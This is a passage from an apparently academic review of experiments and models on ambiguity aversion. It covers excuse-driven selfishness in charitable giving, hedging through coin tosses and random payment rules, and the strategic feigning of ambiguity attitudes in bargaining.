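Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, raise two objections. First, dictators estimated the value of choices they had already made, so they may have remembered them in a flattering way. This weakens the evidence from the estimates but does not explain why the choices themselves differed. Second, ambiguity may simply have made gifts seem less valuable. But the uncertain payment in this game belonged to the unfair division, so lowering its value should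 have made dictators fairer.

Haisley and Weber also found that the effect disappeared when dictators had first shown their own attitude to ambiguity. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, reports that dictators preferred a lottery with known odds to an ambiguous one. If they chose between the lotteries just before the dictator game, they tended not to become more selfish under ambiguity. People who have just treated unknown odds as a drawback cannot easily treat them as an advantage for the recipient.

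Ridout's model explains how this could work. It gives a person one true preference and a set of preferences that they think a good and reasonable person might have. Choosing then has two steps:

1. Keep every option that at least one of the justifiable preferences ranks first.
2. From those, take the option that the true preference ranks highest.

Ridout illustrates the model with an experiment from 1979, in which people chose between two rooms showing films. A person in a wheelchair sat in one room. Subjects typically chose the empty room when the films were different, but not when both rooms showed the same film. A good person might prefer either film, so subjects could justify choosing the empty room by their taste in films, but only when the films differed.

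In the dictator game, suppose everyone in the justifiable set cares equally about both players, but some like ambiguity and others dislike it. With known odds, nobody in the set ranks the unfair division first, so the dictator chooses the fair one. With unknown odds, someone who likes ambiguity might rank the unfair division first, which gives the dictator a justification for taking more money. Ridout describes this as "pretending to be ambiguity-loving". A dictator who has just chosen known odds can no longer pretend to like ambiguity.

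### Valuing the same ticket in two currencies

In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) asked 100 Stanford students to make choices involving money for themselves and donations to the American Red Cross. The study introduced a four-step method for separating excuses from ordinary dislike of risk.

1. Find a donation that is worth as much to the subject as $10 of their own. Each subject chose repeatedly between $10 for themselves and a donation that rose from $0 to $30 in steps of $2. The donation at which they switched is called *X*.
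2. Create two tickets with the same chance of winning. The subject's own ticket pays the subject $10, and the charity ticket pays the Red Cross $*X*.
3. Have the subject value each ticket twice, once against sure amounts of their own money and once against sure donations.
4. Express valuations in the subject's own money as a percentage of $10, and valuations in donations as a percentage of *X*.

If a sure $10 and a sure donation of *X* are equally good, a 50% chance of one should be as good as a 50% chance of the other. Someone who satisfies the independence axiom would therefore give the same percentage in all four valuations. Someone more cautious with the charity's money would give lower percentages for charity tickets, but the currency would make no difference.

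When the ticket and the sure amount go to the same beneficiary, subjects have no selfish reason to distort their valuations, so these comparisons show how they respond to risk itself. Compared with this baseline, a subject who uses risk as an excuse would value their own ticket more when the alternative was a donation, to justify keeping the ticket, and would value the charity ticket less when the alternative was their own money, to justify taking the money.

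The main results come from 57 subjects. When they did not have to trade off their own money against the charity's, they valued the two kinds of ticket almost identically. When they did, they valued their own tickets 5.3 percentage points higher on average and charity tickets 9.8 points lower. When the charity's chance of winning fell from certainty to 95%, subjects marked its ticket down by 8% if the alternative was a donation, but by 32% if the alternative was money for themselves.

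Subjects valued their own risky tickets more when the alternative was a donation, which helps to rule out distrust as the explanation. Fear that the experimenter or the Red Cross might misuse a donation could explain why subjects marked down charity tickets, but not why they discounted their own tickets less for risk. Exley also ran a version in which another student replaced the charity, and the shifts were at least as large.

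With a 95% chance of winning, 42% of subjects ranked the two tickets inconsistently. They valued the charity ticket below their own ticket when they valued both in money for themselves, but not when they valued both in donations.

The 57 subjects do not include 42 who always kept the $10, even when the Red Cross would have received $30. The method can make these people appear to be using an excuse when they are not. Suppose Ben is neutral to risk and would give up $10 only for a donation of $60. The list stops at $30, so the researcher has to record his *X* as $30.

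- Ben's own ticket, with an even chance of $10, is worth $5 to him, which equals a $30 donation. The researcher records 50% against his own money but 100% against donations.
- The charity ticket, with an even chance of a $30 donation, is worth a sure donation of $15, which equals $2.50 of his own money. The researcher records 50% against donations but 25% against his own money.

Ben is consistent throughout, but both gaps make him look excuse-driven. Leaving out people like him avoids this error but also removes the most selfish subjects, who may be the keenest to find excuses.

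### The same method with unknown odds

Garcia and colleagues applied Exley's method to ambiguity. They point out that uncertainty can affect the cost of a gift as well as its benefit. Living kidney donors, for example, cannot predict their expenses accurately. In one study that Garcia and colleagues cite, more than half of 100 donors paid less than $1,000, while about a third paid more than $5,000. A potential donor looking for an excuse not to give could exaggerate the chance of a high bill.

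The experiment had 200 subjects in France, most of them students, who each chose one of three well-known charities. The first step was the same as Exley's, except that the payments were in euros. The researchers dropped 22 subjects who switched back and forth on the first list. That left 178, of whom 71 never gave up €10, even for a donation of €30.

Each ticket had either a known 50% chance of winning, a chance somewhere between 25% and 75%, or a completely unknown chance. Subjects saw on screen a circle divided into winning and losing parts, which kept changing size for the ambiguous tickets. A computer settled those tickets with a procedure designed so that nobody could work out the probability of winning. The table combines the two kinds of ambiguous ticket and gives average valuations as percentages of €10 or *X*.

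| Ticket | Valued against | Known odds, all 178 | Unknown odds, all 178 | Known odds, without the 71 | Unknown odds, without the 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own money | 46.95 | 43.02 | 49.46 | 43.06 |
| Own | Donation | 75.29 | 72.84 | 66.68 | 63.74 |
| Charity | Donation | 45.24 | 39.66 | 46.59 | 41.87 |
| Charity | Own money | 36.07 | 32.82 | 44.00 | 40.68 |

Suppose a subject with average valuations has an *X* of €20, meaning that their first set of choices made a €20 donation worth €10 of their own money. They own a ticket with an even chance of €10. When the alternative is money for themselves, they value the ticket at 46.95% of the prize and would exchange it for €4.70. When the alternative is a donation, they value it at 75.29% of *X* and would give it up only if the charity received about €15.06. If smaller donations are worth proportionally less to them, that donation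 is worth €7.53 of their own money. The ticket's value rises from €4.70 to €7.53 because giving it up would now benefit the charity instead of the subject.

This gap is 28.3 percentage points with known odds and 29.8 with unknown odds. For charity tickets the gap is reversed, as the excuse explanation predicts. Subjects valued these tickets 9.2 points lower against their own money when the odds were known, and 6.9 points lower when the odds were unknown. All four gaps are statistically significant.

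Leaving out the 71 subjects who never gave shrinks the gaps for subjects' own tickets to 17.2 and 20.7 points, but both remain significant. The gaps for charity tickets fall to 2.6 and 1.2 points, and neither is significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.62). This is mainly because the charity gaps fell by more than two thirds, rather than because the sample is smaller, since their standard errors barely grew.

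Garcia and colleagues consider the exclusion very conservative, since it removes the people most likely to make excuses. But Ben's example shows that such people can produce the same gaps without making excuses. So there is good evidence that subjects exaggerated the value of their own uncertain tickets to avoid giving, but only weak evidence that they understated the value of the charity's.

### Does ambiguity excuse more than risk?

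Garcia and colleagues expected unknown odds to be a better excuse than known ones, because people have more freedom to interpret them. But ordinary ambiguity aversion on the charity's behalf accounts for all of the extra reluctance to give when the odds were unknown. When subjects weighed charity tickets against their own money, their valuation of the tickets fell significantly, from 36.07% with known odds to 32.82% with unknown odds. The drop was larger, from 45.24% to 39.66%, when both options went to the charity.

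Unknown odds widened the gap for subjects' own tickets by only 1.5 points (p = 0.49) and narrowed the gap for charity tickets by 2.3 points. Neither change was significant, and results were similar at both levels of ambiguity. Given the standard errors, ambiguity could widen the gap for subjects' own tickets by as much as about 6 points, so a small extra effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

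*Giving in the Face of Risk* (Cettolin, Riedl and Tran, 2016; journal version 2017) provides a third comparison. The recipient's earnings were uncertain in one experiment, and the giver's were uncertain in the other. According to Garcia and colleagues, dictators behaved similarly under ambiguity and risk.

| Study | Whose payment was uncertain | What subjects did | Effect of unknown odds compared with known odds |
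|---|---|---|---|
| Haisley and Weber | The recipient's, if the dictator chose the unfair division | Chose between two divisions | More selfish choices |
| Garcia and colleagues | The subject's or the charity's | Valued tickets in two currencies | No significant difference in excuses |
| Cettolin and colleagues | The recipient's or the giver's | Divided money | Similar giving |

These results conflict less than they appear to. Cettolin and colleagues compared total giving, which reflects both ordinary reactions to uncertainty and any use of it as an excuse, so similar totals could come from different motives. They also found that people's risk preferences helped predict their giving, which suggests that ordinary reactions matter.

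The other two studies may have found different results because they made different options uncertain. Haisley and Weber's dictators could take more money and still imagine that the recipient had a good chance of being paid. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, the selfish option was certain to leave the charity with nothing, so no view of the odds could make that choice look good for the charity. Unknown odds may be most useful as an excuse when the selfish option still gives the other person an uncertain payment.

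Repetition may also have suppressed the effect of ambiguity in Garcia and colleagues' experiment. Their subjects made 273 choices across 13 lists and had many opportunities to reveal their attitudes before facing a conflict, which could have weakened the effect if committing to an attitude removes the excuse, as Haisley and Weber found. But Garcia and colleagues found no sign that subjects behaved differently after valuing uncertain tickets for themselves. This counts against the explanation and also against relying too heavily on prior commitment as a remedy.

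### Replications and rival explanations

Ahumada and colleagues repeated Exley's experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, using fewer lists and a local children's hospital as the charity. They chose a sample size that gave them a 90% chance of detecting effects as large as Exley's. The table compares the three experiments on known odds, leaving out subjects who never gave in the first step.

| Study | Subjects | Rise in value of own ticket against a donation | Fall in value of charity ticket against own money |
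|---|---|---|---|
| Exley | 57 | 5.3 points | 9.8 points |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 56 | 2.1 points (not significant) | 4.7 points |
| Garcia and colleagues | 107 | 17.2 points | 2.6 points (not significant) |

All six shifts are in the self-serving direction, which is evidence that the general pattern is real. But the Pittsburgh students shifted clearly only on charity tickets, and the French subjects only on their own tickets. The charities and the chances of winning also differed between the two groups, so it is hard to say why the results did. Exley's method seems reliable enough to detect excuses in a group, but not to predict which kind of uncertainty people will use as an excuse or how much difference it will make.

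It is also unclear whether some people are habitual excuse-makers. Exley's subjects also played a version of Dana and colleagues' game, and those who avoided information in it marked charity tickets down more than generous subjects did. Ahumada and colleagues found no such link in their own data, and there was none in Exley's data either when subjects were classified in a simpler way, though subjects who were openly selfish in one task tended to be selfish in the other. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that people may behave better after using one excuse, or that the measures are too imprecise to show a link.

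People may instead be responding cautiously because they are unsure how much a donation is worth to someone else, rather than making excuses. Chakraborty and Henkel's *Interpersonal Uncertainty* (2024) tests this idea with tasks that, as *I Choose For You* (2026) explains, are similarly uncertain but have no social component. Selfish-looking patterns appear in those tasks too. This seriously challenges experiments that infer an excuse from low giving alone. Exley's method is less vulnerable because the subject's *X* already reflects any doubt about what a donation is worth. To explain Exley's results, that doubt would have to grow when the researcher added risk to one of the options.

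Difficulty could have a similar effect. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) argues that choices between one's own money and someone else's are complex, and that imprecise perception of amounts may affect apparently altruistic behaviour. Comparing a lottery for one party with a sure amount for the other is harder than comparing two amounts of one's own money. But random mistakes alone should not make subjects value their own tickets more and the charity's less. Subjects would also need to favour their own money when a comparison is difficult.

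They may do so because difficulty is itself an excuse. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) ran three sets of experiments with thousands of subjects and found that people used the possibility of an honest mistake to justify selfish choices. In the earlier working paper, they report that the mistakes disappeared or became much rarer when they removed the selfish motive. Subjects who were merely confused should have kept making them. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister reproduced all the published results from the original data and code, although they criticized the code's poor documentation. This confirms the calculations, but testing the behaviour again would require new subjects.

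### Whether people know they are doing it

None of these experiments can show whether subjects know that their valuations have shifted. A subject who values a ticket at €4.70 in one list and the equivalent of €7.53 in another may be deliberately inventing a reason to keep it, or may sincerely find it more attractive the second time. The choices are the same in both cases. Exley's subjects completed all seven lists of one kind before starting the next, so they could easily have missed the contradiction.

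Haisley and Weber paid dictators for accurate estimates, which gives some reason to think that the beliefs were sincere. Dictators who knew they were exaggerating could have earned more by correcting their estimates. But some may have given up the money to avoid admitting that they had treated the recipient badly. Ridout's model does not settle the question either, because it applies equally to someone who wants to convince an observer or satisfy their own conscience.

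A more direct test would pay subjects to predict their own valuations. Before the main experiment, a researcher could describe the two lists and ask subjects how much they would want for the ticket in each. Those who correctly predicted a higher value against donations would know about the shift, though they might still think it reasonable. Their attitude would still not be feigned, because feigning requires an attempt to influence someone else.

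Asking people to state their attitude to unknown odds in advance could make the excuse harder to use, whether or not they realize they are using it. A foundation could have its staff state how they value uncertain projects before they learn that the money they save will go to their own department. Someone who later wanted to deceive others would have to contradict a written record, and someone deceiving only themselves would have a reason to reconsider. Ridout expects earlier choices to matter less when people are distracted in between or can choose anonymously. So the foundation would do well to keep each statement under its author's name and show it to them when they make the decision.

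## Experiments on randomization: how a coin toss can hide the attitude

Someone who sincerely dislikes unknown odds can make choices that look neutral without meaning to mislead anyone. This can happen when a coin toss, or any other random device with known odds, helps decide which bet they get. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this effect in 1961.

### Raiffa's coin

Suppose a bettor has to bet on Urn I, which holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, and tosses a fair coin to choose the colour: red for heads, black for tails. If *p* is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is

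1/2 × *p* + 1/2 × (1 − *p*) = 1/2.

The *p* cancels, so the odds are now known, as they are for an equal mixture of tickets in the formal models. This is a better bet than red from Urn II when only 49% of its balls are red, and many of Ellsberg's respondents would have chosen that 49% bet over Urn I.

Raiffa meant this as an argument against the Ellsberg choices, since anyone with a coin can escape the unknown odds. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, give four reasons why an averse person might still not toss one. They may not think of it, may not follow the reasoning, may have no coin, or may be unable to stick to the result. The last problem is the hardest to solve. Once the coin has landed on heads, the bettor holds an ordinary bet on red from Urn I, and would rather switch to Urn II or toss again.

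Their experiment addressed all four obstacles. Each of 364 students in California made a single choice for a $10 prize. One box held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Everyone could bet on white, green or yellow. Some students could also choose a coin option, in which a fellow student drew the balls and then tossed a coin, and the experimenters set the bet to green or yellow according to the toss. This option gave students the idea of randomizing, a coin to do it with and a commitment to the result.

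To help with the reasoning, the researchers showed some students short videos before they chose. One explained that betting by coin toss wins half the time, whichever colour comes out. The other explained that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Students without the coin option watched versions about an imaginary coin.

| Videos | No coin option: chose white | Coin option: chose white | Coin option: chose the coin |
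|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% of 58 | 37% of 54 | 26% |
| Case for the coin | 27% of 44 | 29% of 48 | 67% |
| Case against the coin | not tested | 41% of 44 | 41% |
| Both | 58% of 60 | 23% of 56 | 55% |

White wins 49% of the time and the coin wins 50%, so nobody who follows a standard model of ambiguity aversion should choose white when the coin is available. Without any videos, 37% chose white. After both videos the figure was 23% (p = 0.057 on a one-sided test), and more than twice as many chose the coin. The videos contained no new information about the bets, so at least some of the earlier choices probably came from misunderstanding.

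Among students without the coin option, white was more popular after both videos than after none, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that up to 35% of people (58% minus 23%) dislike unknown odds but will accept a coin toss if someone else tosses the coin. The estimate is rough because it compares different groups of students and because the researchers decided to test the difference only after seeing the data. The 23% who bet on white after both videos, even though they could have chosen the coin, do not fit any of the standard models.

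### When the experimenter tosses the coin

Raiffa's coin creates a problem for researchers because many experiments include a similar randomization. To distinguish ambiguity aversion from a belief that the urn is short of red balls, a researcher has to ask about both colours. Most then use a random payment rule, under which the researcher pays for one of the subject's choices, picked by lottery.

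Suppose a subject chooses between the two urns for a bet on red, then does the same for black, and a coin decides which bet counts. If the subject chooses Urn I both times, the chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the urn holds, because the researcher's coin picks the color at random, as Raiffa's does. Choosing Urn II both times also gives 1/2, so an averse subject who sees this has no reason to prefer Urn II and, if Urn I pays slightly more, should choose Urn I both times. The choices then look neutral or even ambiguity seeking, although the subject made them because together they avoid unknown odds.

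Bade (2015), in *Randomization devices and the elicitation of ambiguity-averse preferences*, warned that such hedging could contaminate experimental data. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, used a theorem about statistical decisions to reach a more general conclusion. If people plan all their choices together, can randomize, and stick to the result, their choices will always look like those of someone maximizing expected utility, even if their preferences conflict with Savage's theory. This is true even of people who follow Wald's minimax rule.

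In *Experimental elicitation of ambiguity attitude using the random incentive system*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) worked out what a maxmin subject would do in a common type of experiment. The subject states which known chance of winning is as good as a bet on red, and then does the same for black. The researcher picks one of the two answers at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the answer, the subject gets the corresponding bet on the urn. Otherwise, the subject gets a lottery with that number as the chance of winning.

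Take a subject who thinks the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. The honest answers are 0.3 for red and 0.3 for black. But if the subject gives the same answer *r* for both colours, the overall chance of winning is

*r*/2 + (1 − *r*²)/2,

whatever the urn contains. The first term is the chance of getting a bet on the urn and winning it, and the second is the chance of getting a lottery with known odds and winning that. Answering 0.3 gives a 60.5% chance of winning, while answering 0.5 gives 62.5%, the highest possible. So the subject does best by answering 0.5 for both, just as a neutral person would.

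The effect also occurs when the interval is not centred on one half. If the subject thinks the probability of red is between 0.6 and 0.8, the honest answers are 0.6 for red and 0.2 for black. These add up to 0.8, and the gap between 0.8 and 1 reveals the aversion. Under random payment, the best answers are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, so the gap disappears.

### Two bags and a 20-cent difference

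Random payment hides aversion only if subjects treat their choices as one plan, which economists call integration. Subjects who isolate their choices consider each as if it were the only one, and so answer honestly. In *Randomize at your own risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) ran an experiment with 434 subjects to test whether people integrate or isolate their choices.

Two bags each held two poker chips. The known bag held one red chip and one blue one, while the unknown bag could hold any combination of the two colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so subjects who chose the known bag gave up 20 cents of the possible prize to avoid the unknown odds. The researchers counted subjects as strictly averse if they chose the known bag for every colour they had to bet on at these prizes.

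The five treatments differed in the number of questions and in when a die roll selected the one that counted.

| Treatment | Questions | Die roll | Strictly averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1, on a colour the subject chose | none | 50% of 84 |
| Before | 2 | before the choices | 28.7% of 87 |
| After | 2 | after the draw from the bags | 25.3% of 87 |
| Before-6 | 6 | before the choices | 25 to 29% of 87 |
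| After-6 | 6 | after the draw from the bags | 25 to 29% of 89 |

The share of strictly averse subjects fell by almost half under random payment. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the averse subjects considered each choice in isolation, while the rest behaved as if they had integrated their choices. Adding four more questions made no difference.

Guessing would produce very similar figures. A subject who picks a bag at random chooses the known one half the time in a single question, and chooses it in both of two questions a quarter of the time. But guessing would also make all four combinations of answers equally common. Instead, subjects most often chose the unknown bag twice, and they rarely chose the unknown bag for red and the known bag for blue. In the six-question treatments, guessing would have made 75% of subjects contradict themselves, which did not happen. Most subjects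 in those treatments who were not strictly averse looked neutral or very slightly averse rather than ambiguity seeking, as the hedging explanation predicts.

Even so, the researchers could not show that subjects had worked out the hedge. Some may have followed a rule of thumb that happened to produce the same choices.

### Does it matter when the die rolls?

Baillon and colleagues had suggested in their theoretical paper that rolling the die before subjects answer might solve the problem. In the Before treatment, each subject held a sealed envelope containing the question that counted, and knew that their answers could not change it. Two conditions determine whether this should make an integrating subject answer honestly.

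If a subject prefers to bet on the known bag both when red wins and when blue wins, statewise monotonicity requires her to prefer a lottery between those two bets to a lottery between the same bets on the unknown bag. She reasons, "Whichever question is in my envelope, I would rather have the known bag." Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy showed in 2018 that people who satisfy this condition have an incentive to answer truthfully when they are paid for one question chosen at random.

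Reversal of order means the subject does not care whether the die is rolled before or after the draw from the bags. For this subject, choosing the unknown bag twice always amounts to a 50% chance of €10.20, which is better than a 50% chance of €10. An averse subject who integrates the choices and prefers better prizes cannot satisfy both conditions, because they require opposite answers.

The Before and After results were nearly identical (p = 0.73), which fits reversal of order. This surprised the researchers, who had used sealed envelopes to make the order obvious.

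They then tested an idea about timing, based on models by Kota Saito and by Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang. In these models, an ambiguity-averse person acts as though the bag has the worst possible contents. If someone fills the bag before the coin toss, the toss protects against bad contents. If someone fills it afterward, the the contents could be the worst possible for that result, so the toss offers no protection.

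The follow-up study therefore varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. In two treatments, subjects answered a single question, either before or after the bag was filled. In the other two, a random draw selected the question that would count, and then the experimenter filled the bag. Subjects made their choices either before or after this. If the models were right, random payment should no longer hide any ambiguity aversion.

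The pandemic forced the researchers to stop at 215 subjects instead of the planned 320. Strict aversion was 11 percentage points less common under random payment, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.093). The drop was about half that in the main study, so some subjects may care when the bag is filled, though the pandemic may also have changed who took part. Filling the bag after subjects had answered a single question made no detectable difference, so there was no sign that they were choosing by mentally tossing a coin.

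### A replication that found no effect

In *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity* (2024, revised 2025), Aoyama and Hanaki repeated the three main treatments at four Japanese universities. Prizes were 1,000 yen for the known bag and 1,020 yen for the unknown one. Their sample gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

| Treatment | Original study | Japanese replication |
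|---|---|---|
| Single | 50% of 84 | 35.5% of 110 |
| Before | 28.7% of 87 | 45.5% of 112 |
| After | 25.3% of 87 | 40.5% of 111 |

In Japan, subjects were slightly more ambiguity averse under random payment, but none of the differences was significant. Aoyama and Hanaki also ran an experiment of their own, in which other students had chosen the contents of the unknown box. In that experiment, 44.2% of subjects were strictly averse when they answered one question, and 49.1% were when they answered two and a die determined which one counted.

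The two studies differ by more than chance would easily explain, so averaging their results would not tell us much. Aoyama and Hanaki suspect that the original subjects were more inclined to integrate their choices. In other experiments, the share of people who isolate has ranged from 28% to about 70%. Their explanation is plausible, but neither study measured this tendency separately. Random payment may hide some ambiguity aversion, but researchers cannot assume that it hides half of it.

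Earlier experiments also give reason for doubt. According to Baillon and colleagues, Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler found that only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse subjects liked having a random device choose between bets. Jörg Oechssler, Hannes Rau and Alex Roomets found that about half of their subjects made choices that hedged, whether or not they were ambiguity-averse. But subjects in these experiments answered several questions and were paid for all of them or for one at random, so the payment itself could have provided a hedge.

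### White after a mixed draw

If people often fail to use a hedge, they may also choose bets that every standard model rules out. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) tested whether they do. The 27 subjects, students in St. Louis, were offered the same bets on white, green and yellow, but no coin. Before the bet, a student helper would draw a ball from the unknown box, put it back, and draw again. Subjects had to say in advance which colour they would bet on after each of the four possible results: green twice, green then yellow, yellow then green, and yellow twice.

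After either mixed result, the better plan is to bet on the colour that came out first. Someone averse to ambiguity might want to bet on white instead, because one ball of each colour is little evidence of which colour is more common. But if *g* is the share of green balls, the chance of green then yellow is *g*(1 − *g*), and so is the chance of yellow then green. The two orders are equally likely whatever the box contains, so the order works as a fair coin. After a mixed result, betting on the first colour wins half the time, while betting on white wins 49%.

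The better plan raises the overall chance of winning by 0.02 × *g*(1 − *g*). This gain is positive for every mixture of green and yellow, and zero only if all the balls are the same colour, because a mixed result then cannot occur. The researchers prove more generally that any plan that bets on white after two or more of the four results is worse than some other plan in this way.

Eighteen of the 27 subjects (67%) chose such a plan, and 17 of them bet on white after both mixed results. With so few subjects, the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 83%. The other nine chose plans that fit expected utility. Nobody chose a plan that ambiguity aversion could explain but expected utility could not.

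Maxmin, Choquet expected utility and the smooth model all require monotonicity, so they rule out the majority's plans. Kuzmics and colleagues argue that these models are also unlikely to explain Ellsberg's original choices, since the same motive seems to drive both sets of choices. When they asked the 17 subjects what they would have chosen without the two extra draws, 15 said white, compared with only two of the nine who fitted expected utility. Models that give up monotonicity, including those of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, remain possible.

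The argument has two weaknesses. First, the mistake lowers the chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, or 5 cents on a $10 prize, and few people would notice that the order of two balls can replace a coin toss. Second, many people in the two-ball experiment chose a bet that the standard models rule out, and confusion may explain part of that result.

Another possible explanation is that subjects considered each result in isolation. A subject who thinks only about what to do after "green then yellow" faces an ordinary Ellsberg choice, in which a maxmin bettor could well choose white. The researchers reply that subjects made all four choices at once, so the models should apply to the whole plan. That is the usual way to apply the models, but subjects may not have thought of their choices as a single plan. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the joint claim that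 people follow a standard model and integrate their choices than against the models themselves.

### What a neutral choice can conceal

Hedging can make an averse person look neutral, but it gives a neutral person no reason to look averse. If an experiment with random payment finds aversion, the payment rule probably did not cause it, but if the experiment finds neutrality, some of the subjects may have been averse. Binmore and colleagues and Dembo and colleagues both used random payment, so both sets of results may understate aversion. We cannot say by how much, because the results from Japan conflict.

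Asking only one question and paying for it avoids the problem but provides less information. Someone who chooses the unknown bag for €10.20 may be neutral or ambiguity seeking, may think one colour is more likely, or may be averse but unwilling to pay 20 cents for known odds. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask more questions, and random payment could then distort the answers.

This can weaken the best evidence a seller could have about Anna, a long record of similar choices. Even if all 50 of her choices look neutral in an experiment that paid for only one of them, she may still be telling the truth when she says that unknown odds put her off.

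The seller could instead offer her a ticket on Urn I and toss a coin after the draw to decide its winning colour. This makes the odds known, so if unknown odds were her only objection, she should pay as much as for a ticket on Urn II. If she still offers only $35, the seller has some reason to doubt her explanation. But 23% of the students in California who were offered the coin toss chose to bet on white instead, even after watching both videos, and they had nothing to gain by pretending.

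## Models of reporting: when it pays to feign or hide the attitude

Those students had no reason to pretend, but people who negotiate a price often have one. Suppose two risk-neutral people bargain over the ticket used to compare the formal models. The ticket pays $100 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. In the alpha-maxmin model, where alpha is the weight on the worst case, it is worth $50 to someone who is neutral to ambiguity (an alpha of 0.5) and $30 to someone with an alpha of 1.

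Suppose Anna is neutral and wants to buy the ticket from Carl, whose alpha is 1. If both state their true values and split the difference, the price is $40 and each gains $10. If Carl is honest but Anna feigns aversion, claiming that unknown odds put her off and that the ticket is worth only $36 to her, the price falls to $33 and she gains $17. If Anna is honest but Carl hides his aversion by claiming a value of $44, the price rises to $47 and he gains $17. But if both tell these lies, Anna's stated value is below Carl's, so there is no sale and each misses the $10 gain they would have made by being honest.

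Seeming averse to ambiguity may work against someone buying insurance, who already faces the unknown odds and pays to get rid of them. *Insurance bargaining under ambiguity* (Huang, Huang and Tzeng, 2013) models a negotiation between an insurer who is neutral to both risk and ambiguity and a client who is averse to both. Using the smooth model, it proves that the two sides agree on full cover and that the premium rises with the client's ambiguity aversion. The premium also rises if the probability of a loss becomes more uncertain while its average stays the same. The insurer in this model knows the client's attitude, but the result shows why a real client might want to hide it.

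Whether it pays to feign or hide ambiguity aversion depends on who faces the unknown odds if the talks fail. An owner who fails to sell keeps the ticket, and a client who fails to get insurance still faces a possible loss, so both should hide any aversion. A defendant should also hide it if refusing a plea offer means a trial with unknown odds. A buyer who walks away keeps their money and faces no unknown odds, so they gain by seeming averse.

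### Risk aversion in bargaining

Economists first studied this kind of pretence with risk aversion. Most of their models use John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, in which the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains in utility. Suppose Anna and Carl must divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Anna is risk-neutral, and Carl's utility is the square root of his share. The product is largest when Anna gets $66.67 and Carl gets $33.33. If Carl passes as risk-neutral, they get $50 each.

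Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that replacing one bargainer with a more risk-averse one leaves the opponent better off. This holds for both Nash's solution and a rival one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, as Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the theorems in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two people divide a single good under Nash's solution, each does best to report the least risk-averse utility function that the rules allow, whatever the other reports. Both then claim to be neutral to risk, and they split the good equally.

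Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied the reporting game with several goods. Sobel proved that, apart from a technical restriction, any division the two people could reach if each started with half of everything and then traded at market prices is also an equilibrium of this game. So the result need not be one-sided when both people lie.

These results concern agreements whose outcomes are certain. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that the effect can reverse when an agreement is a gamble that may leave a player worse off than no agreement would. The more risk averse that player is, the better the terms they then get. Anna's purchase of the ticket is such a gamble, since she loses what she paid if the ticket does not win.

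Feigning risk aversion can help a bargainer even when the agreement involves no gamble. In Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, two people demand incompatible shares of what they could produce together, and each decides how long to hold out before conceding. They produce nothing until one of them gives in. In equilibrium, each concedes at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. A more risk-averse person will wait only if the opponent is more likely to give in soon. An opponent who overestimates a person's risk aversion therefore concedes faster, and that person gains by waiting.

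Rausser and Simon also found that the classic result is fragile. They show that for any bargainer there is another who is tougher against every opponent, yet more averse to every gamble except those that could end in a breakdown of the talks or a similarly bad agreement. A bargainer therefore gains by hiding a fear of the worst outcomes rather than caution in general.

*Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining* (Driesen, Lombardi and Peters, 2016) extends these models to ambiguity. The players follow the Choquet model and divide a good under a contract whose terms can depend on an uncertain event, as when an employer and a union tie wages to the state of the economy. The results hold for monotonic solutions, under which nobody loses when the parties have more to share. These include the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not Nash's.

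Under monotonic solutions, a player's risk aversion helps the opponents, but ambiguity aversion hurts them. An ambiguity-averse player gets less value from a contract that depends on an uncertain event, which leaves less for everyone to share. That player prefers their own agreement to the one a less averse version of them would have reached, so they have no reason to hide their aversion. In this model, everyone is certain to get nothing if bargaining breaks down, and only an agreement can bring unknown odds, as for the buyer of the ticket. But the theorem does not show that a neutral player would gain by feigning aversion, and Driesen and colleagues give examples in which the results fail under Nash's solution.

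### What a second bet reveals

A seller who doubts Anna's aversion can learn more from two bets than from one. Bose and Daripa (2016), in *Eliciting Ambiguous Beliefs Under α-Maxmin Preference*, work out what the choices of an alpha-maxmin person reveal. Suppose the person's belief interval for an event runs from *l* to *h*. They value a bet on the event as if its probability were

α*l* + (1 − α)*h*.

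For a bet against the event, the worst case is that the event has probability *h*, so the as-if probability of the opposite event is

α(1 − *h*) + (1 − α)(1 − *l*).

With an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and an alpha of 0.75, both as-if probabilities are 0.4. The first alone looks like ordinary pessimism, but the two add up to only 0.8, which no single probability can explain. The shortfall from 1 is always (2α − 1)(*h* − *l*), or 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 here.

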